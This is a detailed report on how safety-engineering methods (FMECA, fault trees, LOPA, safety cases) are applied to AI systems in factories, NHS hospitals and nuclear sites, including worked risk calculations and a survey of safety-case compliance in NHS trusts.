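| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Corrupted or biased data contaminate the training set | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| The route planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
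| An attacker feeds false data to the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The attack could stop the vehicle from detecting a real obstacle, so it has the highest possible severity, but it comes last on the list. A factory that addressed the risks in order until its budget ran out would deal with the attack after a fault that mainly causes poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

Safety engineers have long known about this flaw. The scores are ranks, like finishing positions in a race, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, and one step up the occurrence scale might mean that a failure happens twice as often or ten times as often. A failure with a severity of 4, an occurrence of 5 and a detection score of 8 would also come to 160, so a fairly frequent bruised ankle could get the same priority as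 a rare death. Small differences in judgement can also change the order. If the team gave the attack an occurrence of 3 instead of 2, its number would rise to 240 and it would move from last place to second.

The usual remedy is to consider severity first. Many firms require action on any failure that scores 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its risk priority number. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. With severity first, Chambers's list would start with the attack, followed by the misreading of surroundings.

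The occurrence column is the hardest for a deployer to fill in. The factory cannot tell how often the vision system misreads a scene, because it notices only the misreadings that make something go wrong. An attack has no natural rate, since it depends on whether somebody wants to carry one out. Some nuclear specialists avoid the difficulty by using categories that leave out failure frequency.

### Fault trees and common-cause failure

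FMECA examines failures one at a time, but many accidents happen only when several occur together. To build a fault tree, engineers write the accident at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach basic events that need no further breakdown. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. Small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate, and probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the events are independent.

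An AND gate for the pallet vehicle shows that a pedestrian who steps into the vehicle's path gets hurt only if the steering software misses her and the laser scanner also fails to stop the vehicle. If the software misses one pedestrian in 100 and the scanner fails one time in 1,000 (invented figures), both fail once in 100,000 times.

The top event in Chambers's tree is a collision with a person or object, and the branches below it include failures of path planning, obstacle detection, the control system and the data pipeline. The tree has no probabilities. Most usefully, it shows "insufficient or biased training data" in two places under the same event number. One bad dataset could therefore cause two failures that look separate on the diagram, and multiplying their probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of both occurring.

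This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Engineers often estimate its effect with a beta factor, β, the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it has in common with another safeguard. If each of two safeguards fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 0.01 and no common causes, the two safeguards fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the safeguards fail together about once in 900 times. Improving the safeguards enough to halve p would then cut the chance of a joint failure only to about half, compared with a quarter if the failures were independent.

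For valves and relays, engineers can estimate β from experience and from features such as different manufacturers, separate power supplies and separate maintenance crews. They have much less evidence for estimating it for two AI models. Even models from rival suppliers may miss the same crouching worker if both suppliers trained on the same public photographs and few of those photographs showed people crouching.

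### LOPA: adding up the layers of protection

Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which also comes from the chemical industry, to check whether the safeguards against one particular accident are sufficient. The engineer estimates how many times a year an initiating event will occur and lists the safeguards, called layers, that could stop it from becoming an accident. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. The engineer multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by these probabilities to get the expected frequency of the accident, then compares the result with a target. A layer should count only if it works independently of the initiating event and of every other layer.

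In the first of Chambers's two scenarios, drift leads to a navigation error once in ten years (0.1 times a year), and the vehicle is on course to hit an object. There are four layers.

| Layer | Chance of failure on demand | Chambers's comment on independence |
|---|---|---|
| An anomaly detector in the vehicle's software puts it into a safe state | 0.1 | May fail along with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
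| An operator overrides the vehicle remotely | 0.1 | The operator may be tired or slow to respond |
| A second collision-avoidance system, based on lidar, stops the vehicle | 0.01 | A different sensor and design make a joint failure less likely |
| An operator presses a hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | Hardware, independent of the AI software |

The calculation is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

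or one collision in a million years. The target is one in 100,000, so the vehicle appears to be ten times safer than it needs to be. Even then the factory would still have to add any control whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk.

The doubts in the right-hand column make no difference to this sum. Chambers notes that the anomaly detector may have the same weakness as the main AI, and still counts it in full. The recalculation that follows is not part of Chambers's study. It gives no credit to the anomaly detector, on the assumption that whatever misled the main AI also misled the detector. It gives none to the emergency stop either. The button's wiring is independent of the software, but a person has to press it, and that may be the same operator who was looking elsewhere when the remote override was needed. The sum becomes

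0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one collision in 10,000 years, which misses the target tenfold. Removing only one of the two layers would give exactly one in 100,000. The original margin is therefore large enough to absorb one worthless safeguard but not two.

Giving neither layer any credit is deliberately harsh. The detector would probably catch some errors, and a colleague standing nearby might reach the button in time. If the other figures are right, the true frequency is between one in a million and one in 10,000 a year, and nothing in the worksheet narrows that range.

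The other figures are uncertain too. Both results depend heavily on the second collision-avoidance system, which is assumed to fail only once in 100 demands. Its sensor differs from the cameras, but the main AI also uses lidar, so dust or a shiny floor might mislead both systems. If the second system failed once in ten demands, the harsher calculation would give one collision in 1,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 100 demands would take about 300 realistic trials without a failure. A factory could run these trials with dummies and obstacles, provided it knew which conditions to include. The credit for the remote override assumes that the operator reacts correctly nine times in ten, which needs testing in experiments on human oversight. If an operator takes two seconds to respond, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, travels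 three metres in that time.

Research on safety monitors supports the concern about the anomaly detector. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often treat its perception of its surroundings as correct. Such a monitor could approve a route that avoids every known obstacle even though the vision system has missed a person. One solution is to keep the safeguard entirely separate, but without access to what the main AI has detected, it may stop the vehicle too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines a compromise for self-driving cars in which a simpler safety layer uses some information from the machine-learning layer. The safety layer can then no longer be assumed free of faults, but its formal guarantees still hold if the information comes from an independent function, such as lane detection,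 that the car already needs for safe driving. For a deployer, this means asking the supplier exactly what information passes between the main AI and its safeguards.

The second scenario rests more on conventional engineering. A person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path, again 0.1 times a year, and the target is stricter, at one collision in a million years. The layers are the anomaly detector (0.1), conventional safety laser scanners (0.01), the lidar system (0.01) and physical barriers (0.1), which together give one collision in ten million years. Without the anomaly detector, the vehicle would meet the target exactly. However, the scanners and the lidar both rely on laser light, and treating them as a single layer would give one collision in 100,000 years, ten times worse than the target. The factory would also have to check how it arrived at 0.1 entries a year. If it counted only people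 who had already got past the barriers, it could not count the barriers again as protection.

### Drift and when to reassess

Chambers concludes that the four methods can be adapted to AI-based autonomous systems and that the approach could help firms meet regulators' expectations for simple systems, though he calls it only an initial step. He adds that protection layers cannot be assumed to be independent, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries, and recommends a mix of algorithmic, human and physical controls.

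Two of his conclusions need some caution. He reports that most AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms, but this result was almost inevitable because the assessment did not consider hardware faults or crossover faults between hardware and software. He also regards the case study as practical evidence for the adapted methods. It shows that engineers can fill in the worksheets for an AI system, but it includes no accident records and no comparison with other methods. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* is better designed to provide such evidence, because it compared FMECA and another traditional method with STPA and a second systems-based method, using three cases of automated or remotely controlled mining.

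His conclusion about time affects deployers most. A conventional risk assessment describes a machine that stays much the same until someone modifies it, and the factory reviews the assessment every year or so. Drift can make the assessment out of date without anyone touching the vehicle. If the factory does its review in January and puts a glossier coating on the floor in February, the vision system could misread reflections for eleven months before the next review.

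Chambers wants firms to move from one-off assessments to management that responds to triggers and continues throughout the system's life, but he warns that both periodic and trigger-based reassessment can miss some risks that change over time. A trigger works only if someone recognises the change as relevant. A manager who switches to a cheaper supplier of overalls has no reason to think of the pallet vehicle. But if the new overalls are dark and the vision system is poor at detecting dark objects, the risk has changed for everyone who wears them. Gradual changes, such as a camera lens clouding over, may have no single moment that would set off a trigger.

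Counting accidents would reveal the problem too late. In the drift scenario, the factory expects a navigation error once in ten years. If drift tripled that rate, about three years in four would still pass without an error. The factory would learn more by counting frequent minor events, such as the times the scanner has to stop the vehicle because the steering software has not. A rise from two of these stops per 1,000 trips to six would be visible within weeks on a busy site. The supplier would have to provide the logs, and someone would have to decide in advance what rate of stops would take the vehicle out of service. Chambers recommends drift detection, retraining triggers and bias audits, among other measures, but accepts that suitable monitoring methods still have to be developed.

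The worksheets would also have to fit into a safety case, a wider argument that the vehicle is safe. Hawkins and McDermid (2026), in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, propose combining ethics, system-level safety engineering and AI assurance in one safety case, and their examples include autonomous factory vehicles. The four methods could supply some of the evidence for such a case, and the log of scanner stops could be used to check whether the case still held.

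### Safe Work Australia's guidance

Australia has already published the kind of general guidance that HSE has promised. Safe Work Australia, a national policy body, writes model workplace safety laws, and state and territory authorities enforce their local versions. Safe Work Australia released guidance on AI and digital technologies on 23 July 2026, according to Thomsons' *AI at work*. By then, New South Wales had passed a law clarifying that safety duties extend to risks from AI and digital systems (Grellman and Duan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and workplace safety*).

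Like HSE, Safe Work Australia says that AI may bring new risks, but that the process for managing them is the same as for any other workplace hazard. Employers must remove the risks where that is reasonably practicable and otherwise reduce them as far as they reasonably can. The agency's four steps are to identify the hazards, assess the risks, control them, and then monitor and review the controls. It says employers must consult workers throughout, including before introducing a technology that may affect health and safety. At the factory, this would give the night shift a chance to mention that they move the barriers.

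Most of the hazards on the list concern the effects of AI on working life, such as algorithms that push people to work faster, constant surveillance, and jobs left with only the difficult tasks after AI takes over the routine ones. Chambers's worksheets cover none of these. A pallet vehicle that never touches anyone could still exhaust the people who load it if it arrives every 40 seconds and they cannot slow it down.

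There is much less guidance on physical danger. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026), a four-page fact sheet, covers autonomous machinery and robots in one row of a fifteen-row table. According to that row, misuse or a malfunction, such as the failure of proximity sensors, could crush workers or expose them to hazardous substances. Another row covers software updates that might disable sensors or alarms. The suggested controls are similarly general, and include human oversight, audits, training and advice from IT and safety experts. The factory manager would find no guide words, scores, failure rates or target frequencies, and no completed assessment of a similar vehicle. For a method, Safe Work Australia refers employers to its existing codes of practice on managing workplace risks.

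At this level of detail, a small firm can follow the four steps without hiring a specialist, and the steps apply to rostering software as well as to robots. They also avoid the false precision of a LOPA calculation based on guesses. But an employer could complete all four without asking whether the anomaly detector and the main AI were trained on the same data. The guidance is only four months old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on injuries.

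Safe Work Australia is more definite about suppliers and reviews. Designers of AI must give the businesses that use their products adequate information about potential health and safety risks, including the hazards they have identified and how to control them. An employer must review its controls when they are not working, when a new hazard appears, when consultation shows a need, or when a health and safety representative asks for a review on one of these grounds. It must also review them before any change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring risks the existing controls may not handle. Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* notes that updates initiated by the software provider can alter risks. If the vehicle's supplier installs updates overnight without notice, the factory cannot review its controls in time, so it needs a contract that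 lets it delay an update until it has checked the vehicle.

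## Hospitals: a safety case that the deployer must write

NHS England, which leads the health service in England, expects a hospital that buys clinical software to write its own safety case before using it. HSE asks for nothing comparable from a factory with a driverless pallet vehicle. Manufacturers and deployers follow separate, paired standards from the Data Coordination Board (DCB). DCB0129 covers manufacturers' assessment of the risks in a product's design. DCB0160 covers deployers' assessment of the risks of using the product with their own staff, patients and equipment. The NHS introduced the standards in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018.

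A manufacturer can send the same safety case to every customer, but each hospital has to do its own DCB0160 assessment, even if another hospital has already assessed the same product. The manufacturer must give the hospital its DCB0129 safety case report, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, it would have to disclose only the residual risks. A hospital can therefore learn more than the factory manager did, although the report is a summary and may leave out some test results.

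The report also lists "transferred" controls, which the manufacturer relies on the hospital to carry out. The manufacturer of a note-taking tool might assume, for example, that a doctor checks every draft. If the hospital never makes that check part of its clinics' routine, the manufacturer's argument for safety no longer holds.

Both standards cover risks to patients but not to staff. They apply to health IT systems such as electronic patient records, and to medical software that runs inside them, such as a drug interaction checker. They do not apply to software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump, or to medical software that is not part of a health IT system.

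The law gives health bodies some room to depart from the standards, although people in the NHS usually call them mandatory. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the background paper for a consultation in 2026, explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. In law this generally means they must consider a standard seriously and need a good reason to depart from it. Parliament has since replaced "have regard to" with "must comply" in the underlying Act, and in February 2026 it extended the Act to IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these stronger powers when it revises the standards.

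### The steps of DCB0160

Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust (TEWV), which provides mental health services, has published its own procedure for meeting the standard. Under TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), senior managers appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who also understands risk management. The officer oversees the assessment, approves the documents and advises the managers on whether to start using the system. The managers remain accountable for the decision.

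TEWV does not give its safety officers delivery targets that could conflict with objective advice. An officer whose bonus or reputation depended on a launch date would have a reason to play down a hazard. But the officer still works for the trust. And unlike offshore safety cases, which HSE had to accept, the trust's safety case does not need an outside regulator's acceptance.

The officer's team then writes a clinical risk management plan setting out the assessment's scope and participants. The trust also has to define the level of risk it will accept. To find hazards, the team studies the supplier's documents and holds a workshop with people from several disciplines. TEWV's procedure includes the structured what-if technique, which is similar to a HAZOP study but less rigid. The group asks questions such as "What if the system goes down during a night shift?"

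The team keeps a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its causes, its controls and who is responsible for it. It scores the severity and likelihood of harm, decides on controls and scores the risk again with the controls in place. If the residual risk is unacceptable and the clinical benefits do not justify it, the project stops until the team has found further controls.

The team then compiles this work into the safety case report, and the officer must make sure its conclusions are objective. After launch, the officer evaluates incidents and updates the documents when the supplier or the trust changes something. The duty continues until the trust decommissions the system. Decommissioning can itself be hazardous, for example if old allergy records do not transfer to the replacement.

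### A wrong dose in a clinic letter

Ambient scribing tools, often called AI scribes, record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft notes or letters. Suppose a rheumatologist tells a patient to take 15 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, but the tool drafts a letter to the patient's GP that says once a day. The rheumatologist approves the letter in a busy clinic, the GP prescribes from it, and the patient takes seven times the intended dose, which can damage the bone marrow and kill.

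The entry in the hospital's hazard log might look like this. The scores are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A clinic letter gives the wrong dose |
| Causes | The tool mishears the doctor or loses a detail when it summarises; the doctor trusts the draft and only skims it |
| Effect | The GP prescribes the wrong dose and the patient takes a fatal overdose |
| Initial score | Medium likelihood, major consequence: 3 |
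| Controls | A doctor reviews and approves each letter before anyone acts on it; training covers dose errors; the tool sends text straight to the right patient's record; staff regularly audit a sample of letters |
| Residual score | Low likelihood, major consequence: 3 |
| Responsible | The clinic's lead consultant; the supplier for the link to patient records |

The controls follow NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which reached its second version in January 2026. The link to patient records matters because copying and pasting can put text in the wrong patient's notes. Auditors would need the sound recording as well as the transcript, since a transcript that already contained the error "once a day" would match the letter. NHS England suggests asking the supplier how long it keeps each type of data.

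The scores use the matrix in the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 1 needs no further action, and a 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth. A 3 is undesirable and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

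In the example, the controls reduce the likelihood from medium ("possible") to low (it could happen, but on the great majority of occasions will not). The score stays at 3 because the matrix gives both combinations the same number. To reach 2, the hospital would have to claim that the likelihood is very low, meaning negligible or nearly so. A team that wants to launch the tool might be tempted to make that claim, and the matrix has no figures to check it against.

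The matrix also doesn't specify whether the likelihood refers to one letter or to a year's work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool writes a dangerous dose in one letter in 5,000, that doctors catch nine in ten of these errors, and that GPs and pharmacists catch nine in ten of the rest. One letter in 500,000 would then seriously harm or kill a patient. The likelihood for a single letter is negligible, which gives a score of 2. But a trust that sends 500,000 letters a year should expect about one such case a year, so the likelihood over a year is high and the score is 4, which is unacceptable.

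Even that calculation may be optimistic, because the two checks, like some of the safeguards on the factory vehicle, may not be independent. A GP may trust an odd dose because a consultant has approved the letter.

The choice of consequence is also debatable. The matrix classes the death of one patient as major and the deaths of several as catastrophic. A doctor who misspeaks in one consultation endangers one patient, but a faulty software update could endanger several by dropping the words "once a week" from letters across the trust. If the likelihood is low, changing the consequence from major to catastrophic raises the score from 3 to 4.

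Two careful hospitals could also give the same scribe the same score and reach opposite decisions, because trusts can disagree about which scores are acceptable. TEWV, which names its five risk levels instead of numbering them, accepts low and moderate residual risks. It accepts significant risks if it has evidence that they are as low as reasonably practicable, and high or very high risks in exceptional cases if a clinical risk-benefit analysis justifies them. The Core Information Standard's matrix has no such exception, and any score of 4 or 5 requires action.

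### What NHS England gives hospitals that use AI scribes

NHS England's guidance on AI scribes is much more specific than anything HSE has published on AI. It warns of missing or incorrect information, delayed outputs and lost context, as when a tool records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. It tells hospitals to ask suppliers how often their products make errors or omit things, and to ask for evidence from the kinds of clinicians who will use them. It also says hospitals should collect and analyse their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

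Two of the warnings concern problems that an ordinary software assessment could miss. A scribe may work less well for people with speech disorders or some regional accents, and for those who speak English as a second language. An audit that reported only an average error rate could hide this. Users can also, perhaps without meaning to, type instructions that take the product beyond its intended purpose. If a doctor asks a scribe what she forgot to cover in the consultation, the hospital is using a function that perhaps nobody has assessed.

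A hospital can pilot a scribe for up to four months, but it must still meet the safety standards during the pilot. NHS England warns that a hospital may be liable for a patient's claim even if the supplier's product caused the harm, because the hospital cannot delegate its duty of care. It recommends contracts that set out each party's liability. In September 2026 NHS Resolution, which runs the indemnity schemes for NHS organisations, published its own guidance on liability for AI.

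Some of the promised help is late. The January guidance said that templates for hazard logs and safety cases would follow in early 2026. By May, NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* was promising examples of both during 2026 and 2027. The same page says that a national planning framework directs NHS organisations to deploy the technology "at pace". A hospital that deploys quickly may therefore have to write its hazard log before it has seen an official example.

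NHS England runs a national registry of suppliers, which holds evidence each supplier has provided. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It does not endorse any supplier. Hospitals can get the documents from the registry instead of requesting them, but they still have to judge whether the evidence is convincing.

Another source of confusion is whether a scribe is a medical device. NHS England's January guidance said that a tool that summarises consultations with generative AI "likely would qualify" as one. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has since taken a narrower view. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA does not regulate some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters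 or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of these products to consider carefully what information and practices they need to deploy them safely. The hospital's own DCB0160 assessment is more important for these scribes because no device regulator oversees them.

The benefits of AI scribes may well justify some risk. In a study sponsored by NHS England, clinicians using them spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the notes. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has begun to examine scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) states that the use of AI scribes is accelerating before people fully understand their effects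 on safety.

### How many systems have safety documents

For years nobody knew how many hospitals followed the standards, because no central body monitored compliance. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues published the first national figures in 2025, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. They sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England. Trusts run hospitals and other services, and the boards plan and fund care in each region. Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave a usable count of their systems, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used at ten trusts counts as ten deployments, because each trust needs its own assessment.

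Fewer organisations could describe their safety documents, so each result below is based on a different number of deployments, which is why the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Safety case reports held | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
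| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

In the median organisation, 25.6% of systems had both reports. This is higher than the 17.3% for all deployments because organisations with many systems tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every system, and the one with the most systems had 50. Sixteen organisations had no systems with both reports.

Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that 10,470 of the 14,747 deployments may have no assurance. Applying the 70.1% in their results gives about 10,340, so "more than 10,000" is safer than the exact figure. Both figures depend on organisations without records being similar to those with records. Those without records may have less assurance, since a trust that keeps no list of its clinical systems is unlikely to have assessed them all.

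The total is uncertain because trusts disagreed about what counts as a health IT system. Some reported three systems and others more than 1,000. One organisation thought only its five core patient record systems were within scope. The real number of deployments that need a safety case is therefore probably higher.

The study covered all kinds of digital technology and did not report AI separately, so it cannot show whether hospitals assess AI more or less carefully than other software. It also counted reports without judging their quality. The researchers know of safety cases that were barely altered templates or copies from other organisations. The lead author sells clinical safety services to digital health companies and would gain from stricter enforcement, though the figures come from the NHS organisations themselves.

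### Missing documents and unsafe systems

A system without a safety case may still be safe. Many of the undocumented systems are old, and some predate the standards. In October 2024 a council of NHS clinical safety officers argued that the risk is probably lower for systems that have run without trouble for many years. One trust told Oskrochi and colleagues that it had started its clinical safety process only in 2022 and had decided to apply it only to new systems and upgrades. It makes sense for a trust with few safety officers to start with new products, because nobody has had time to find their faults.

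Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for years while staff blame the harm on something else. A coding error in QRISK2, which GPs use to estimate the risk of heart disease, went unnoticed or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. Faults in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. The researchers also doubt that many old systems have gone without an update since 2012, and an update should prompt a review.

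These cases weaken the argument from a long record of safe use, which also misled the people who assessed the Nimrod, but they do not show that a safety case would have found the faults. Nobody has compared the rate of harm from systems with and without safety cases. The study also had no information on how complex or critical each undocumented system was, so the 70% figure counts an unassessed rota tool and an unassessed prescribing system equally. The council's argument does not apply to a newly bought AI scribe, because the hospital has no long record of using it.

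### Why compliance is low

In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up in BMJ Innovations. They analysed the free-text answers from the 2025 survey and unpublished data on safety officers. A press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, gives totals of 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, while the original paper gives 204 and 14,747. The main percentages are the same, so the difference does not affect the conclusions.

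On average, each organisation had the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in integrated care boards. These figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers have other duties. Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior job, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. This gives safety a senior representative but leaves the work to some of the busiest staff.

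The average trust in the 2025 study had 107 deployments. With 1.3 officers, each officer would be responsible for about 82. Assuming a working year of 220 days, the officer would have less than three days per deployment to read the supplier's report, run a workshop, write the safety case, follow up incidents and review every update. Oskrochi and colleagues add that officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

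The follow-up identifies three other causes besides the shortage of officers' time: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective assurance processes. The causes reinforce one another. Some trusts did not request DCB0129 documents when buying software, and a trust with no central register of systems cannot tell which documents are missing. The researchers had only short written answers and could not ask for clarification, so these explanations are less certain than the counts.

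They propose combining central assessment with local risk management. At present, if a hundred trusts buy the same scribe, each must assess it separately. A central team with the right specialists could instead test once how often the scribe gets doses wrong and how well it handles different accents. Each trust would then concentrate on what only it can see, such as whether its clinics are too rushed for doctors to read the drafts, or whether the scribe works properly with its patient records. However, a mistake by the central team would affect every hospital at once, and a trust could treat central approval as a reason to skip its own assessment.

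The researchers also want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, to enforce the standards. They propose several grades of safety officer, with more demanding qualifications for more complex work, and ways for trusts to share information about common hazards and incidents.

### What NHS England thinks is wrong with the standards

NHS England ran its consultation on the two standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It accepts in its background paper that AI, including ambient voice technology, brings new kinds of risk that the current standards do not adequately address. The standards were written for software that a supplier designs, builds and delivers in a single sequence, but suppliers now release small changes in short cycles. A hospital that wrote a safety case for an AI scribe in January may be using a noticeably different product by March.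 Modern systems also exchange data across organisations, so an error in a hospital letter can spread to a GP's records and then to a prescription.

Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also identified gaps in the standards' coverage of AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after launch. Participants widely supported a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for systems that pose greater risks. The groups thought no existing standard could replace the two NHS ones, and called for better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards.

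Tiers could ease the shortage of safety officers by letting them spend less time on low-risk products. Someone would also have to decide which tier a scribe belongs in, and the disagreement over whether scribes are medical devices suggests that this would not be easy. NHS England's paper describes a mature system with thousands of trained safety officers, which is hard to reconcile with an average of one full-time officer per organisation. Many of them presumably work for manufacturers or do the job part-time. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and then revise the standards.

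### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. In research that the MHRA published earlier that year, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance.

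One of the main proposals is staged authorisation, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The MHRA would let hospitals use a new AI model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. The first hospitals would have to show they were ready for AI. If readiness included a complete set of safety documents, only 13 of the 204 organisations that replied in 2025 would have qualified.

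The Commission also wants AI medical devices to be monitored continuously while in use, because one approval cannot cover a product that changes after launch or performs differently in different hospitals. Manufacturers would have ways to report declining performance, the public could look up incidents involving a particular device, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines. A hospital could then learn about a scribe's dose errors elsewhere before they happened in its own clinics. But the monitoring might not cover scribes that the MHRA does not treat as medical devices. The Commission has recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make it clearer which products count.

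Deployers would have their own duties under what the Commission calls a shared-responsibility model. HTN reports that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should record each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. A hospital could then insist, for example, on notice before updates or access to recordings for its audits. The Commission hopes such contracts will stop frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a product is in use.

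In return, the health departments would develop an "AI readiness toolbox" for particular medical products, which hospitals could use to assess themselves and set up controls and governance. Hospitals that shared their own approaches and risk controls would get access to a collection of emerging practice from elsewhere. The toolbox would reduce the duplicated work of trusts working out the same hazards separately, but someone in each trust would still need time to use it. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely.

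The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after they reach the market and managing them safely throughout their lives.

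## Nuclear sites: sorting AI systems by autonomy and by whether failures can be seen

A nuclear operator writes its own safety case, as a hospital does, but an outside regulator then examines it. Nearly all nuclear installations in Great Britain need a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and its inspectors assess safety cases when ONR decides whether to permit an activity. There is no separate procedure for AI, and the operator has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) with the AI in place.

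ONR's inspectors work from its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) and from more detailed guides on particular technologies. The principles cover subjects from the siting of reactors to human error. They are meant to keep inspectors' judgements consistent and are not sufficient as design standards. Inspectors decide how deeply to apply the guides. Operators can use the principles and the guides to find out what ONR expects a safety case to contain.

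As in other industries, an ALARP argument normally starts from good practice, and ONR has found that sites following good practice generally have risks that are at least tolerable. AI has hardly any established practice, so operators must argue much more of the case themselves.

### The two-part test for computer systems

Software is too complex for the usual ways of estimating reliability. A programming mistake is present from the start but may have no effect until an unusual combination of inputs occurs. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023, due for review this month), therefore sets out a two-part test.

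The first part, "production excellence", concerns whether the developer made the system well. The developer should have started from a clear and complete specification, followed recognised standards and tested every function, with people outside the design team checking the work. The second part, "independent confidence building", requires a team independent of the supplier to examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. Strong evidence for one part can reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them and also re-examine how the developer made the system, because similar mistakes may remain elsewhere.

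The test determines how much an operator can rely on a computer system. Without a robust justification, ONR generally limits the claim to about three failures in every ten demands, which is barely a safeguard at all. With one, the best claim it currently considers justifiable for a single system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Statistical testing can support such a claim. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

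(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing every test falls to 1% after about 46,000 tests. An operator whose system passes them all can be 99% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

An operator that buys software needs the supplier's cooperation for both parts. For example, static analysis, which looks for faults in a program without running it, requires access to the code.

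### Why learned systems strain the test

In 2026 the safety consultancy Adelard completed two studies of AI for ONR. One of them, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, explains why systems that learn from data fit both parts of the test badly.

Production excellence depends on a complete specification. If engineers could write down the correct response to every image, they could probably program it and would not need AI. The written requirement for a vision system is therefore general, such as "identify people in the image", and the training examples supply the rest. Engineers find and remove many mistakes in ordinary software by tracing each requirement to a particular part of the code, but they cannot do this with a trained model. Development methods also change so quickly that a standard could soon be out of date.

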